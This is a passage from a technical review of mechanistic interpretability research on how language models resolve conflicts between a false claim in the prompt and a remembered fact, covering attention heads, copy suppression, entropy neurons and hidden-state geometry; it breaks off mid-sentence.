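Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, scored all 384 heads of Pythia-1.4B in this way. They put a sentence such as "The capital of Poland is London" before a question about the same country. They made 62,992 prompts by pairing 248 countries with one another's capitals. They looked for heads that consistently supported one answer on a sample of 200 prompts, then multiplied each candidate's output by a factor $\alpha$ and kept the heads with the strongest effect.

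The most influential head was head 7 of layer 15, which the researchers call a memory head because it supports the known capital. Before any change, the model gave the known capital on 43% of all prompts and the context answer on 26%. When they multiplied the head's output by −0.7, the known capital fell to 4% and the context answer rose to 86.2%. The negative factor reverses the head's output rather than just silencing it, so the head pushes against the capital it would normally support. The result is therefore good evidence that the head carries the known answer, but weaker evidence of how much the model usually relies on that head.

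Restoring known answers was harder, as strengthening the memory head raised the share of known answers only to 50%. Yu and colleagues suggest this is because facts come from the MLP blocks, so changing attention alone may not be enough.

The head also seems to handle geography rather than truth in general, since many of the words it promotes most strongly are geographical. When Yu and colleagues made the same change on a dataset covering many kinds of fact, the model gave both the known and the context answers less often, and gave more invalid answers.

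### The "Redefine" prompts

Ortu and colleagues took their 10,000 prompts from that broader dataset, CounterFact. A typical prompt is "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". Although GPT-2 small completes each fact correctly without the false statement, it ranked the context answer above the known answer in 96% of cases. The context answer began to lead after the fifth layer, and attention blocks contributed more to that lead than MLP blocks did.

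A few heads accounted for much of this. Four heads in layers 9 and 10 strongly supported the context answer. Two others, L10H7 and L11H10 (head 7 of layer 10 and head 10 of layer 11, counting from zero), provided about 70% of the support for the known answer. All six attended mainly to the false word. The first four copied "Google" to the output, while L10H7 and L11H10 lowered its score by 1.13 and 1.05 on average. These two heads contributed less to the score of "Apple" than the average head in their layers, so their support for the known answer came entirely from lowering the score of "Google".

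Removing both heads cut the share of known answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. When Ortu and colleagues instead multiplied these heads' attention to the false word by five, the share rose to about 50%. Doing the same to three heads in Pythia-6.9B raised the share from 30% to about 50%. This changes only two of the 33,264 attention values in GPT-2 small and three of the 270,848 in Pythia.

"Redefine" could be read as an instruction to accept the false sentence, which would make the answer in the context correct. In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with nine other openings, including "Repeat" and "This is true". The important heads in GPT-2 small supported the same answers each time.

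Sentence structure made much more difference. Campregher and colleagues rewrote some sentences in the form "Consider the iPhone. It was developed by Google", and others in the same form but starting with "Many people know" instead of "Consider". The table shows how often GPT-2 small gave the known answer when they multiplied the two heads' attention to the false word by 1 (no change), 5 or 10.

| False sentence | Sentence to complete | ×1 | ×5 | ×10 |
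|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | 4.1% | 50.3% | 52.7% |
| "Consider" | Plain | 21.9% | 76.5% | 54.3% |
| "Consider" | "Consider" | 0.5% | 29.0% | 44.8% |
| "Many people know" | "Many people know" | 0.1% | 29.9% | 33.0% |

When the two sentences share a structure, the model almost always copies the false answer. Induction heads would produce this behaviour, because the words before the blank match the words before "Google". Changing only the structure of the false sentence raised the share of known answers from 4.1% to 21.9%, so part of the 96% copying rate depends on the repeated wording.

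### Suppressing falsehoods or any copied word

L10H7 and L11H10 might lower the score of "Google" because it contradicts the remembered answer, or they might do this to any word the model is about to copy. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) had already described L10H7 in the second way, with no reference to truth. In its example, "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" because the word has already appeared. L10H7 detects that prediction, attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which leaves more probability for the right word, "war".

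They checked each step against the head's weights. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to a token puts that token among the ten whose scores the head lowers most. For 95.7% of tokens, a prediction of that token draws the head's attention to it more than to any other. McDougall and colleagues then stripped the head of everything except these two behaviours and compared the result with removing the head's direct effect altogether:

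$$\text{share explained}=1-\frac{\overline{D}_{\text{stripped}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{removed}}}$$

Each $\overline{D}$ is the average KL divergence from the model's normal predictions on ordinary web text. Copy suppression explained 76.9% of L10H7's effect, so it accounts for most of what the head does on ordinary text, even when the text contains no false statements.

In a conflict prompt, the heads that copy "Lyon" would trigger its suppression, so L10H7 can lower the score of "Lyon" even if the model never learned the capital of France.

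Campregher and colleagues tested the two explanations by putting the true word in the first sentence, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple." If the heads detect falsehood, they should not suppress "Apple" here, because it is true. But the share of correct answers fell steadily as the researchers strengthened the heads. In GPT-2 small, it dropped below 90% at a factor of 5 and below 70% at a factor of 10. In Pythia-6.9B, it was also below 70% at a factor of 10, and most wrong answers were words such as "the" and "also".

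This is strong evidence for copy suppression. A factor of 10 is far outside the heads' normal range, but McDougall and colleagues found the same behaviour at normal strength. The damage from suppressing a true word is smaller than the gain from suppressing a false one, perhaps because recall also supports the true word, which can then lose some of its score and still come first. This explanation is simpler than assuming that the heads are partly sensitive to truth.

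Copy suppression also affects how to interpret the 50% that Ortu and colleagues achieved. In 62.3% of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject contains the right answer, as "Microsoft Word" contains the name of its maker. With the heads strengthened tenfold, GPT-2 small gave the known answer on 71% of these prompts but on only 23% of the others. On the others, it gave neither answer 45% of the time. Once the heads had suppressed the false word, the model often found the right one elsewhere in the prompt instead of recalling it. Pythia-6.9B depended less on such hints. On prompts without them, strengthening its heads raised the share of known answers from about 30% to about 40%.

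The evidence for copy suppression is weaker outside GPT-2 small, and in larger models a head's role can depend on the type of answer. Campregher and colleagues found that each of the most influential heads in GPT-2 small always supported the same side, either the context answer or the known answer, though its strength varied with the type of answer. In Pythia-6.9B, head L24H5 supported the context answer when the answer was a place and the known answer when it was a language. Its average $\Delta$ over all prompts was 0.03, so a search for heads with a large average effect would miss it.

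Removing one suppressing head can also make its effect look smaller than it is. If L10H7 is missing, the copied word reaches the last layer with a higher score, and L11H10 suppresses it more strongly. McDougall and colleagues call such compensation self-repair. In a separate task about names, the two heads together accounted for 39% of the self-repair after the researchers removed the heads that copy the right name.

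### Suppressing a forbidden answer

An instruction can also make a model suppress a word. *Forbidden Facts* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) told Llama-2-7b-chat to complete factual sentences truthfully without using one banned word. On questions the model could answer, banning the correct word lowered that word's odds more than a thousandfold compared with banning an incorrect one.

They divided the model's final state into 1,057 components: the token's starting vector, 1,024 attention heads and 32 MLP blocks. Then, in the final sum of the run where a wrong answer was banned, they replaced components with those from the run where the right answer was banned. Replacing the 35 most important components (28 heads and 7 MLP blocks) was enough to reproduce the full suppression on average. For the 13b and 70b versions, which have many more components, it took 36 and 34.

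The ten most important heads gave 19.6% of their attention on average to the banned word, compared with 0.9% for other heads, and they tended to lower the score of the word they attended to. They could also suppress a word that wasn't banned. When the banned word was "floor", the model completed a sentence about the Golden Gate Bridge with "California" 96.3% of the time. Adding "from California" to the assistant's description cut this to 17.7%, and "San Francisco" became the top answer. As with L10H7, a correct word can lose much of its score because of where it appears in the prompt.

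### Removing the heads that read the context

Suppressing a false word doesn't guarantee that the model will give the known answer, so a better test is to stop the model from reading the false word. In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) divide the influential heads into memory heads, which recall the known answer, and context heads, which retrieve the stated one. They used only questions about capitals, kept those that each model answered correctly on its own, and put a false sentence before each one.

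To score a context head, they replaced the head's output with its output on a prompt where a placeholder stood in for "Lyon", while holding all the other heads fixed:

$$S=\big[P(\text{Lyon})-P(\text{Paris})\big]_{\text{normal}}-\big[P(\text{Lyon})-P(\text{Paris})\big]_{\text{head replaced}}$$

If the lead of "Lyon" falls from 0.3 to −0.1 when the head can no longer attend to the word, $S$ is 0.4. Jin and colleagues zeroed the outputs of the heads that worked most strongly against the desired answer. They used separate development questions to choose how many heads to remove.

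Removing the heads that worked against memory raised the share of known answers from 49.7% to 93.7%, averaged over eight models of up to 13 billion parameters. Removing the heads that worked against the context raised the share of context answers from 50.3% to 88.8%. The method transferred less well to other kinds of fact. In GPT-2 XL, removing heads selected using facts about capitals raised the share of known answers from 42.2% to 74.4% for official languages, but only from 41.5% to 53.1% for continents.

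For these models and questions, the false sentence probably made "Lyon" outweigh "Paris" without erasing it. Setting a head's output to zero adds no information about France, so the "Paris" that reappears must come from the rest of the model while it processes the conflict prompt. The heads are also mostly in the middle and late layers, after much of the usual recall has taken place.

Jin and colleagues also found one source of the known answer by blocking the last position in GPT-2 XL from attending to different parts of the prompt. When the model was answering "Paris", blocking attention to "Lyon" made "Paris" more probable, but blocking attention to "France" in the false sentence made it less probable. The model was using the false sentence itself to recall the correct answer. "France" comes before "Lyon" in that sentence, so the false word can't affect what the model recalls at "France".

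### Heads that change sides

Jin and colleagues claim that memory heads and context heads may be mutually exclusive. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, tested whether heads in a 26-layer Gemma model keep their roles when the false claim is more elaborate. They asked the model about capitals after either a single false sentence or a coherent passage that argued for the false answer. The table lists the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the context answer after the single false sentence.

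| Head removed | Context answer, sentence | Known answer, sentence | Context answer, passage | Known answer, passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | −0.03 | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | −0.04 | +0.08 | −0.04 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.08 | −0.17 | +0.09 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.03 | −0.13 | +0.07 |

After a single false sentence, removing any of the four heads makes the known answer less likely, so all four support that answer. After a coherent passage, the last two support the context answer instead. Li and colleagues conclude that a head's role depends on the state it receives from earlier layers.

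Whole layers showed a similar pattern. Removing almost any layer made the known answer less likely on clean prompts and more likely after a coherent passage. Some of this follows from the starting probabilities. After a coherent passage, the known answer has a probability of only 0.03, so removing part of the model can lower it only slightly but can raise it a lot. On clean prompts the reverse is true. Measuring log-odds instead of probabilities would make the comparison fairer. The starting probabilities can't explain everything, though, because removing either of the first two heads still lowered the known answer's probability after a passage.

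The benefits of removing individual heads didn't add up when several were removed together. Removing the head with the largest effect raised the probability of the known answer after a passage from 0.03 to 0.12, and removing the top three raised it to 0.24. Removing the top ten raised it only to 0.14, although removing each of the ten alone had helped. Later heads take input from earlier ones, so removing one head changes the effect of removing another.

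Li and colleagues offer a small mathematical model of how one head could serve both sides. It is a transformer with two layers and one head per layer, which has to perform two tasks. One is to recall a fact about a subject, and the other is induction copying. The second head can handle both. If a prompt contains a cue for each task, the model gives the recalled answer when

$$e^{C_2}\,C_4 > e^{C_1}\,C_3$$

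Here $C_2$ is the head's attention score for the subject, and $C_4$ is the strength with which it writes the corresponding answer. $C_1$ and $C_3$ are the same quantities for the word to copy. If the two writing strengths are equal, the answer whose attention score is higher by 1 gets 2.7 times the weight of the other. A modest change in the prompt could therefore switch the head from one answer to the other. Li and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that ordinary training can produce such a head. Their proof shows that one head can play both roles, but not that the heads in Gemma work this way.

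Li and colleagues address this by running the model twice on the same conflict prompt. The first run records the outputs of a few chosen heads, and the second adds scaled copies of those outputs, positive or negative, at the same heads. Because the first run is unmodified, a change at one head can't distort the values recorded at another. Across six kinds of fact, Gemma gave the correct answer after only 0.2% of the coherent passages. The two-run method raised this to 73.4%, compared with 42.4% for the pruning method of Jin and colleagues. Gemma got only 78.1% right without any context, so the method restored most of the accuracy lost to the passages. Li and colleagues selected the heads using only four examples, all about capitals. Since both runs use the conflict prompt, the correct answers can't have been copied from a run without the false passage. Even a coherent false passage therefore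 probably doesn't erase most known answers in this model.

### Changes in the prompt and in training

If a head's role depends on its input, a list of memory heads and context heads may hold only for the prompts used to identify them. *Memory vs. Context?* (September 2026) shows how much a model's answers can change between prompts, though it did not examine individual heads. Fouilhé and colleagues varied how they presented the same false capital. When the prompt stated it twice instead of once, the Pythia models gave the context answer 85% to 97% of the time. Changing the sentence to "The capital of France is not Lyon" made little difference in the smallest Pythia model, as if it were copying the word regardless of the denial, but lowered the share of context answers by 42 percentage points in Pythia-12B.

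Unrelated text between the false sentence and the question raised Pythia-2.8B's share of context answers above 90%. When the same text came first and the false sentence was directly before the question, the share was only 40.7%. Simple copying would not explain this difference, and a head that favoured recent words would have the opposite effect.

Across the 31 models, larger models tended to give the known answer more often, but training after the initial stage had no consistent effect. It lowered the share of known answers by an average of 12.7 points in Qwen3 and raised it by 20.9 points in the instruction-tuned Ministral models. It remains unclear whether this training changes the heads or only the inputs they receive. In every model family, the logit lens showed a decisive gap between the two answers only in the second half of the layers, which fits the late positions of most of the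 heads described above.

### Entropy neurons

MLP blocks may also restrain copying. Each consists of thousands of neurons, and a neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how active it is. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, studied entropy neurons, which change how spread out the answer probabilities are while having only a moderate effect on their order. They looked for neurons in the last layer that have little effect on the differences between logits and a high value of

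$$\rho=\frac{\lVert V_0^{\top} w\rVert}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

Here $w$ is the vector that the neuron adds, and the columns of $V_0$ are directions that the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero. A $\rho$ of 1 means that $w$ lies entirely in the span of those directions.

Such a neuron can still affect the output through normalisation. Suppose the part of the state that the unembedding matrix reads has length 3. If the neuron adds a component of length 4 at right angles to this, in a direction the matrix doesn't read, the total length becomes 5. Normalisation then divides by 5 instead of 3, so every difference between logits shrinks to 60%. A lead of 4 for "Lyon" over "Paris" becomes 2.4, which cuts the odds from about 55:1 to 11:1.

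Tighidet and colleagues used prompts that state something false and then repeat the start of the sentence. They fixed the activity of entropy neurons at its average value and compared the effect with that of doing the same to 100 random sets of neurons of the same size. In Phi-1.5, they counted 12 entropy neurons. Of the answers that had matched neither the context nor the model's memory, 2.5% switched to the context answer, against 0.3% for random sets. Only 0.4% of the known answers switched to the context answer, against 0.2% for random sets. The overall effect was larger than that of about 99% of the random sets in Phi-1.5, Llama-3-8B and GPT-2, but only 91% in Mistral-7B and 92.5% in Pythia-1.4B.

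Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons inhibit copying from the context. The direction of the effect supports this, but more than 99% of known answers in Phi-1.5 stayed the same after the intervention, so these neurons rarely determine whether the model answers from memory or from the context. Rescaling alone cannot change "Paris" to "Lyon", because it shrinks the gaps between the answers' scores without changing their order. The few switches must come from a small additional effect that the neurons have on that order.

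### When the false sentence weakens recall

The MLP blocks that recall facts about a subject may play a much larger part. In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) studied models that accept both text and images. Each prompt began with a false written statement, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo", then named the subject again or showed a picture of it, and asked about it. They kept only cases where the model could identify the subject and knew the fact.

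Models often gave the known answer when shown a picture but not when given the name. When asked which country a building is in, Gemma-3-12B gave the known answer 83.0% of the time with a picture and 2.2% with a name. The gap varied widely across models and question types, and was small in Gemma-3-27B.

To explain the gap, Paraselli and colleagues measured the log-probability of the known answer minus that of the context answer in three of the smaller models. They first disabled the MLP blocks at the position of the name or picture, five layers at a time. This shifted the models strongly towards the context answer when the input was a picture, but had much less effect when it was a name, as though those blocks were already contributing little.

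When they then stopped the name from attending to the false statement, the balance shifted sharply towards the known answer. Most of that shift disappeared when they kept that attention blocked but reset the MLP outputs at the name to their values from the ordinary conflict run. So when the name can attend to the false statement, the MLPs at that position contribute less to the known answer. The same intervention had little effect on pictures.

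Paraselli and colleagues propose that this happens because a model needs several layers to work out what a picture shows, and by then it is too late for the false statement to interfere with recall. To test this, they took the picture's state from a late layer of a run without the false statement and inserted it at the first layer of the conflict run. With the subject identified from the start, the model's share of known answers fell close to the level for names.

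This is the best evidence so far that a false statement can reduce recall as well as outweigh it. Kukreja and colleagues found that recall at the subject's position barely changes, but their context was an irrelevant sentence, while this one concerns the subject. The intervention blocked attention to the whole passage, so the effect may not depend on the contradiction, and a true sentence about the subject might reduce recall as well. When Jin and colleagues put both a true and a false sentence before the question, GPT-2 XL stopped drawing the known answer from the subject and copied it from the true sentence.

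Reduced recall at the second mention of a subject also does not affect recall at the first. Paraselli and colleagues found that also blocking attention in later layers made the known answer slightly less likely again. They suspect that the model also recalls facts about the subject within the false statement, and that attention in later layers can retrieve them. This matches what Jin and colleagues found in GPT-2 XL, where "Paris" came partly from the word "France" in the sentence about Lyon.

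## Rotation and length: the geometry of the shifted hidden state

Heads that copy "Lyon", heads that suppress it and MLP blocks that recall less about France all affect the answer by changing what goes into the residual stream. The interference vector is the sum of these changes up to a given layer:

$$\Delta^{l}=x^{l}_{\text{conflict}}-x^{l}_{\text{clean}}$$

Researchers usually compute the shift in the hidden state at the last token of each prompt, where the model predicts the answer. Adding this shift can change the clean state's length, direction, or both. In *Simulated Adoption*, Zhang and Lin (2026) argue from this geometry that a misled model still has the known answer but bypasses it.

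### Why direction decides the answer

Most recent open models, including the Llama and Qwen families, use a kind of normalisation called RMSNorm. It rescales a state $x$ with $d$ entries to the fixed length $\sqrt d$, then multiplies each entry by a learned constant, which one can fold into the unembedding matrix. The logit of a token $t$ is therefore

$$z_t=\sqrt d\;\frac{x}{|x|}\cdot w_t=\sqrt d\,|w_t|\cos(x,w_t)$$

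Here $|x|$ is the length of the state, and $w_t$ is the token's output vector, its row of the matrix. Changing the final state's length without changing its direction leaves every logit the same, so a false sentence can lower the logit of "Paris" only by turning the final state away from the output vector for "Paris".

The cosines involved are small. States in Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 entries, so $\sqrt d$ is 64. If the output vector for "Paris" has length 1, a logit of 15 requires a cosine of only 0.23, an angle of about 76 degrees. The state therefore points mostly in other directions even when the model is about to answer "Paris". A drop of 0.1 in the cosine lowers the logit by 6.4.

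Length matters more before the last layer. Each block receives a normalised state, so its output doesn't depend on the incoming state's length. The model adds that output to the unnormalised state. The same addition rotates a longer state less, so lengthening the state at layer 10 weakens the influence of later blocks.

Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, moved the hidden states in eight middle layers of Pythia-410M by a fixed distance, either by changing their length or by rotating them in a random direction. The states were typically 15 to 25 units long. At a distance of 1 unit, rotation raised the model's loss on ordinary sentences by 0.368, while changing the length raised it by 0.009. Vardhan and Teja report a ratio of 42.9, though it is imprecise because the smaller figure is so close to zero. At 20 units the ratio was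 only 1.4.

Grammar showed the opposite pattern. The model originally preferred correct forms, such as "The dogs run" over "The dogs runs", in 89.5% of cases. Moving the hidden states by 5 units lowered this to 69.1% when the move changed their length, but only to 87.9% when it changed their direction. Length therefore affects what a model computes. Vardhan and Teja found different patterns in models with RMSNorm, so their ratios may not apply to the models in most studies of knowledge conflict.

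*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) gives a general reason to expect information to lie mostly in direction rather than length. Random vectors with thousands of entries tend to have nearly equal lengths, and normalisation removes much of the remaining difference. In 18 models of 7 to 120 billion parameters, Guda found that hidden states varied most from prompt to prompt in directions nearly at right angles to the predicted token's output vector. A vector that points mostly away from the correct token's output vector is therefore normal in these models.

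### Dilution and interference

Zhang and Lin test two hypotheses about how a false context lowers the correct answer's logit. Under the first, which they call manifold dilution, the context makes the state longer, so the part that points towards the correct answer becomes a smaller share of the whole. They measure this with the norm ratio:

$$\gamma=\frac{|x_{\text{clean}}|}{|x_{\text{conflict}}|}$$

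Dilution predicts a ratio below 1. The second hypothesis, orthogonal interference, holds that $\Delta$ is nearly perpendicular to the correct token's output vector, so the cosine between them would be close to 0. Zhang and Lin contrast this with a cosine of −1, which they call direct suppression.

The difference is easier to see in two dimensions, with the first coordinate along the correct answer's direction and the second along a competing answer's. The clean state is (10, 0), and its score, the first coordinate divided by the state's length, is 10/10 = 1.

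| Vector added | New state | Length | Score for correct answer | Cosine of added vector with correct direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−5, 0) | (5, 0) | 5 | 1 | −1 |
| (0, 10) | (10, 10) | 14.1 | 0.71 | 0 |
| (−3, 7.14) | (7, 7.14) | 10 | 0.70 | −0.39 |

In the first row, the state only shrinks, which doesn't change the prediction. In the second, the state keeps all 10 units in the correct direction, but they count for less because the state is longer. In the third, the state loses 3 of those units and its length stays the same. After normalisation, the last two states point in almost the same direction, so the output step would give almost the same prediction for both. The prediction therefore doesn't show whether the state lost part of the correct answer or only gained a competitor.

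The length gives some information about this. Expanding the square of the new length gives

$$|x+\Delta|^2=|x|^2+2\,x\cdot\Delta+|\Delta|^2$$

If the interference vector $\Delta$ leaves the length of the old state $x$ unchanged, $x\cdot\Delta$ must equal $-|\Delta|^2/2$, which is −30 in the third row. Because this product is negative, $\Delta$ cancels part of the old state. In the example, the old state lies entirely in the direction of the correct answer, so the cancelled part belongs to that answer. In a real model, the cancelled part could represent something else.

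Zhang and Lin also derive how a small interference vector changes a logit. With the constant $\sqrt d$ restored, the change is

$$\delta z_t\approx\frac{\sqrt d}{|x|}\Big[\Delta\cdot w_t-(\Delta\cdot\hat x)(\hat x\cdot w_t)\Big]$$

where $\hat x$ is the clean state scaled to length 1. The first term measures how far $\Delta$ points towards the token's output vector, and the second corrects for the change in length. If $\Delta$ merely shrinks the state, the two terms cancel.

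For the second row of the table, both terms are zero, although the score falls by 0.29. The approximation fails because the added vector is as long as the state itself. Zhang and Lin therefore use an exact formula for a vector at right angles to both the state and the output vector:

$$z_{\text{new}}=\frac{z_{\text{old}}}{\sqrt{1+|\Delta|^2/|x|^2}}$$

When the two lengths are equal, the formula gives the 0.71 in the table. The formula is the paper's derivation of dilution, but it assumes that the interference is orthogonal to the original state. Adding an orthogonal vector both lengthens the state and rotates it, so the two hypotheses make different predictions only if the interference vector also cancels part of the original state.

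### Three models that changed their answers

Zhang and Lin sampled 300 questions from the exam collection MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro. They added contexts that presented a wrong answer as a fact or as the preferred one, giving 1,500 trials. They kept only trials in which the model had answered correctly in a neutral setting and then switched to the suggested answer. They compared the hidden states at the last token in each layer. The correct token's logit dropped most in the final fifth of the layers, often from a strongly positive value to near zero or below.

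| Model | Norm ratio | Cosine of interference vector with correct token's output vector |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | about 1.01 | −0.115 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.978 | −0.060 |
| GLM-4-9B | 1.06 | −0.146 |

Only Llama's state became longer, and Zhang and Lin reject dilution as a general explanation. The evidence against it is stronger than they suggest, because a norm ratio of 0.978 lowers a logit by only about 2%, for instance from 15 to 14.7. That is far too little to explain the drop even in Llama. Dilution alone also can't make a positive logit negative or change which answer ranks first.

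Entropy neurons offer a separate test of dilution because they can lengthen the final state in directions that have little direct effect on the output. Tighidet and colleagues found that these neurons write unusually long vectors in GPT-2, as expected if they work by changing the state's length, but shorter vectors than other neurons in Llama-3-8B. Even so, when the Llama neurons were fixed at their average activity, 6.2% of the answers that had matched neither the context nor the model's memory changed to the context answer, compared with 3.3% in GPT-2. Dilution may therefore slightly restrain copying from the context, rather than help a false context succeed.

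### Whether the known answer is bypassed

Zhang and Lin conclude that the false context rotates the hidden state while "leaving parametric memory structurally intact but functionally bypassed". They base this mainly on the cosines, which are much closer to 0 than to −1.

However, almost any two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions have a cosine near 0. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine is typically about 0.016 in size ($1/\sqrt{4096}$). Llama's −0.060 is nearly four times that, and GLM's −0.146 is more than nine times. The interference vectors are thus mostly unrelated to the correct token's output vector, but they point away from it more than expected by chance. Under the logit formula, a component of this size can have a large effect on the token's logit.

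The cosines are also compatible with complete erasure. Suppose a clean state has length 100 and a component of 12 along the output vector for "Paris". The conflict state has the same length but points 60 degrees away and has no component along that vector. The interference vector then also has length 100, with a component of −12, so its cosine with the output vector is −0.12. That is within the range Zhang and Lin report, although the conflict state no longer contains any support for "Paris". A cosine near −1 would require the false context to change almost nothing except the score of one token, so the absence of such a value is weak evidence that the known answer survives.

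Zhang and Lin also find that the cosine predicts how far the correct token's logit falls. A straight-line fit to the cosine accounts for most of the variation in that fall, with a share ($R^2$) of 0.90 in Qwen and 0.87 in GLM. But the change in the logit, $\Delta\cdot w_t$, equals $|\Delta||w_t|\cos(\Delta,w_t)$, so a close fit is nearly guaranteed if the lengths vary little between cases. The result confirms that the formula describes these states well, but it isn't independent evidence of how the model resolves a conflict.

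MMLU questions are multiple choice, so the "correct token" is presumably an option letter. If so, the geometry, like the Decision Scores of Wang, Li and colleagues, tracks only letters and can't show whether the model still represents the fact behind the correct letter. Testing that requires another method, such as the experiments in which removing attention heads restored the answer "Paris".

Zhang and Lin also treat a stable length as a sign that the model confidently adopts the false claim. But the length of the final state does not affect the output, so it does not measure confidence. The spread of the answer probabilities would be a better measure.

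### The missing comparison with harmless text

Zhang and Lin kept only the trials in which the model changed its answer, so they could not compare these with trials in which it read a false claim but did not change its answer. If both produce similar interference vectors, the geometry shows that the model read the claim, but not why its answer changed. They also had no prompts with harmless text. Any added text changes the hidden state, so some of the interference vector may be unrelated to the conflict.

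Lou and colleagues, who choose the layer for steering by the angle between clean and conflict states, computed the average shift in the hidden state when a prompt gains a passage that contradicts the known answer, agrees with it or is irrelevant. The three shifts pointed in nearly the same direction. The contradicting shift had a cosine of 0.899 with the agreeing shift (an angle of 26 degrees) and 0.879 with the irrelevant one (28 degrees). Most of the average shift caused by a contradicting passage therefore comes from the presence of a passage and not from the contradiction.

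Lou and colleagues then used each direction to steer models towards known answers. The next table gives the share of known answers without steering and the percentage points each direction added.

| Dataset | Known answers without steering | Gain, direction from contradicting text | Gain, from agreeing text | Gain, from irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaConflict | 15.9% | +70.6 | +56.7 | +58.1 |
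| MacNoise | 46.2% | +27.3 | +20.9 | +15.9 |
| MemoTrap | 67.1% | +17.0 | +4.6 | +8.2 |
| CounterFact | 36.0% | +18.4 | +10.1 | +13.1 |

The direction from contradicting text worked best every time, and Lou and colleagues take this as evidence of something beyond general sensitivity to context. But the direction from irrelevant text produced between 48% and 82% of the same gain. Much of the shift that steering reverses therefore seems to be the model's general response to having a passage to read. To isolate the conflict, one could subtract the state after an agreeing passage of similar length instead of the clean state. The resulting vector would be smaller than those Zhang and Lin measured and might relate differently to the correct answer.

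### Adding only part of the shift

The measurements so far don't show which part of the interference vector changes the answer. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Interaction in Hypernetwork-based Continual Learning*, tested this by splitting the shift into two parts:

$$\Delta_{\parallel}=(\Delta\cdot\hat x)\,\hat x,\qquad \Delta_{\perp}=\Delta-\Delta_{\parallel}$$

The shift has two parts, one parallel to the clean state and one perpendicular to it. Zhang and Lin instead measured the cosine between the shift and the correct token's output vector.

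Zheng and colleagues used questions that Qwen3-8B could already answer. In the main experiment, a second network converted a false fact into an adapter, a small set of extra weights for the model, and the prompt did not contain the fact. They then ran the clean prompt without the adapter, added either the perpendicular or the parallel part of the adapter's shift at a single layer, and measured the probability of the false answer. Adding the perpendicular part at the last token of the prompt raised that probability substantially, especially from the middle layers onwards. Adding the parallel part there had a much weaker effect at nearly all layers. According to Zheng and colleagues, false facts in the prompt also act mainly through the perpendicular part.

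This is causal evidence, but normalisation makes the outcome unsurprising. Adding the parallel part usually just stretches or shrinks the clean state. In the example with two states 60 degrees apart, it would halve the clean state's length and leave its direction unchanged. The two parts also differ in length (50 and 87 units in that example), and Zheng and colleagues didn't match their lengths, whereas Vardhan and Teja did. The location of the effect is more informative. Neither part had much effect at the last token of the subject, so whatever in the shift favours the false answer seems to be at the end of the prompt. The test could have missed weaker recall at the subject, because it measured the rise of the false answer and not the fall of the known one.

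In another experiment, the prompt and the adapter supplied different false answers. The model gave the prompt's answer in 57.1% of cases, the adapter's in 27.2% and the known answer in 8.75%. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the two false statements, the model still followed the prompt in 70.7% of the cases where it had done so before. This result, like the similar directions that Lou and colleagues found, suggests that a model's response depends largely on where a claim appears, regardless of its content.

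### Forcing a correct or an incorrect answer

*How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (Marín, 2026) uses forced-completion probing, which compares a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question by appending each to the question in a separate run. A third run appends nothing. One of the 300 questions asks whether a patient taking the blood thinner warfarin should use aspirin or acetaminophen for a headache. Aspirin is the wrong answer because it increases the risk of bleeding.

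At each layer, Marín subtracts the hidden state of the run without an answer from the hidden states of the runs with the correct and incorrect answers, which gives the displacements $d^{+}$ and $d^{-}$. In six models of 1 to 13 billion parameters, the cosine between the two displacements fell from 1.00 at the start to between 0.65 and 0.80 in the middle layers, an angle of roughly 37 to 49 degrees. Their average lengths stayed within 5.5% of each other. Individual questions varied more, with a standard deviation of up to 0.22 in the length ratio at the final layer.

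This resembles the pattern Zhang and Lin found, in which direction changes while length stays nearly constant. But both runs in Marín's experiment append the same kind of answer, so there was little reason to expect one displacement to be longer on average. The equal lengths rule out larger shifts as a simple signal of wrong answers, but show little else.

Marín also used the logit lens to compare the two candidate answers. The figures below are the correct answer's share of the two answers' combined probability. For the run with the incorrect answer, they come from the layer with the lowest average share.

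| Model | Correct answer appended, final layer | Incorrect answer appended, lowest layer | Odds for the incorrect answer in the last column's layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 13B | 0.77 | 0.08 | 11.5 to 1 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.76 | 0.08 | 11.5 to 1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.93 | 0.08 | 11.5 to 1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.79 | 0.13 | 6.7 to 1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.82 | 0.25 | 3 to 1 |
| StableLM-2 1.6B | 0.72 | 0.32 | 2.1 to 1 |

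Despite the paper's title, the models favour the wrong answer once it is in the text. Marín suggests that the model may be detecting that the answer is wrong and rejecting it, or may simply be conforming to the token it is given. Conformity fits the results better, because Gemma favours whichever answer it has just been given, with a share of 0.93 for the correct answer and 0.92 for the incorrect one. Contextual entrainment would have the same effect.

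Marín proposes but did not run a control that could help separate the readings. It would append an unrelated word about as common as the real answers. If the model favoured that word over the correct answer just as strongly, its response to "aspirin" could be explained without reference to truth. If the model responded this way only to plausible wrong answers, it would be more likely that the model is sensitive to the facts.

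### A patching result that doesn't fit the design

To find where the preference arises, Marín copied the state from the correct run into the incorrect run at one layer at a time. The recovery score is

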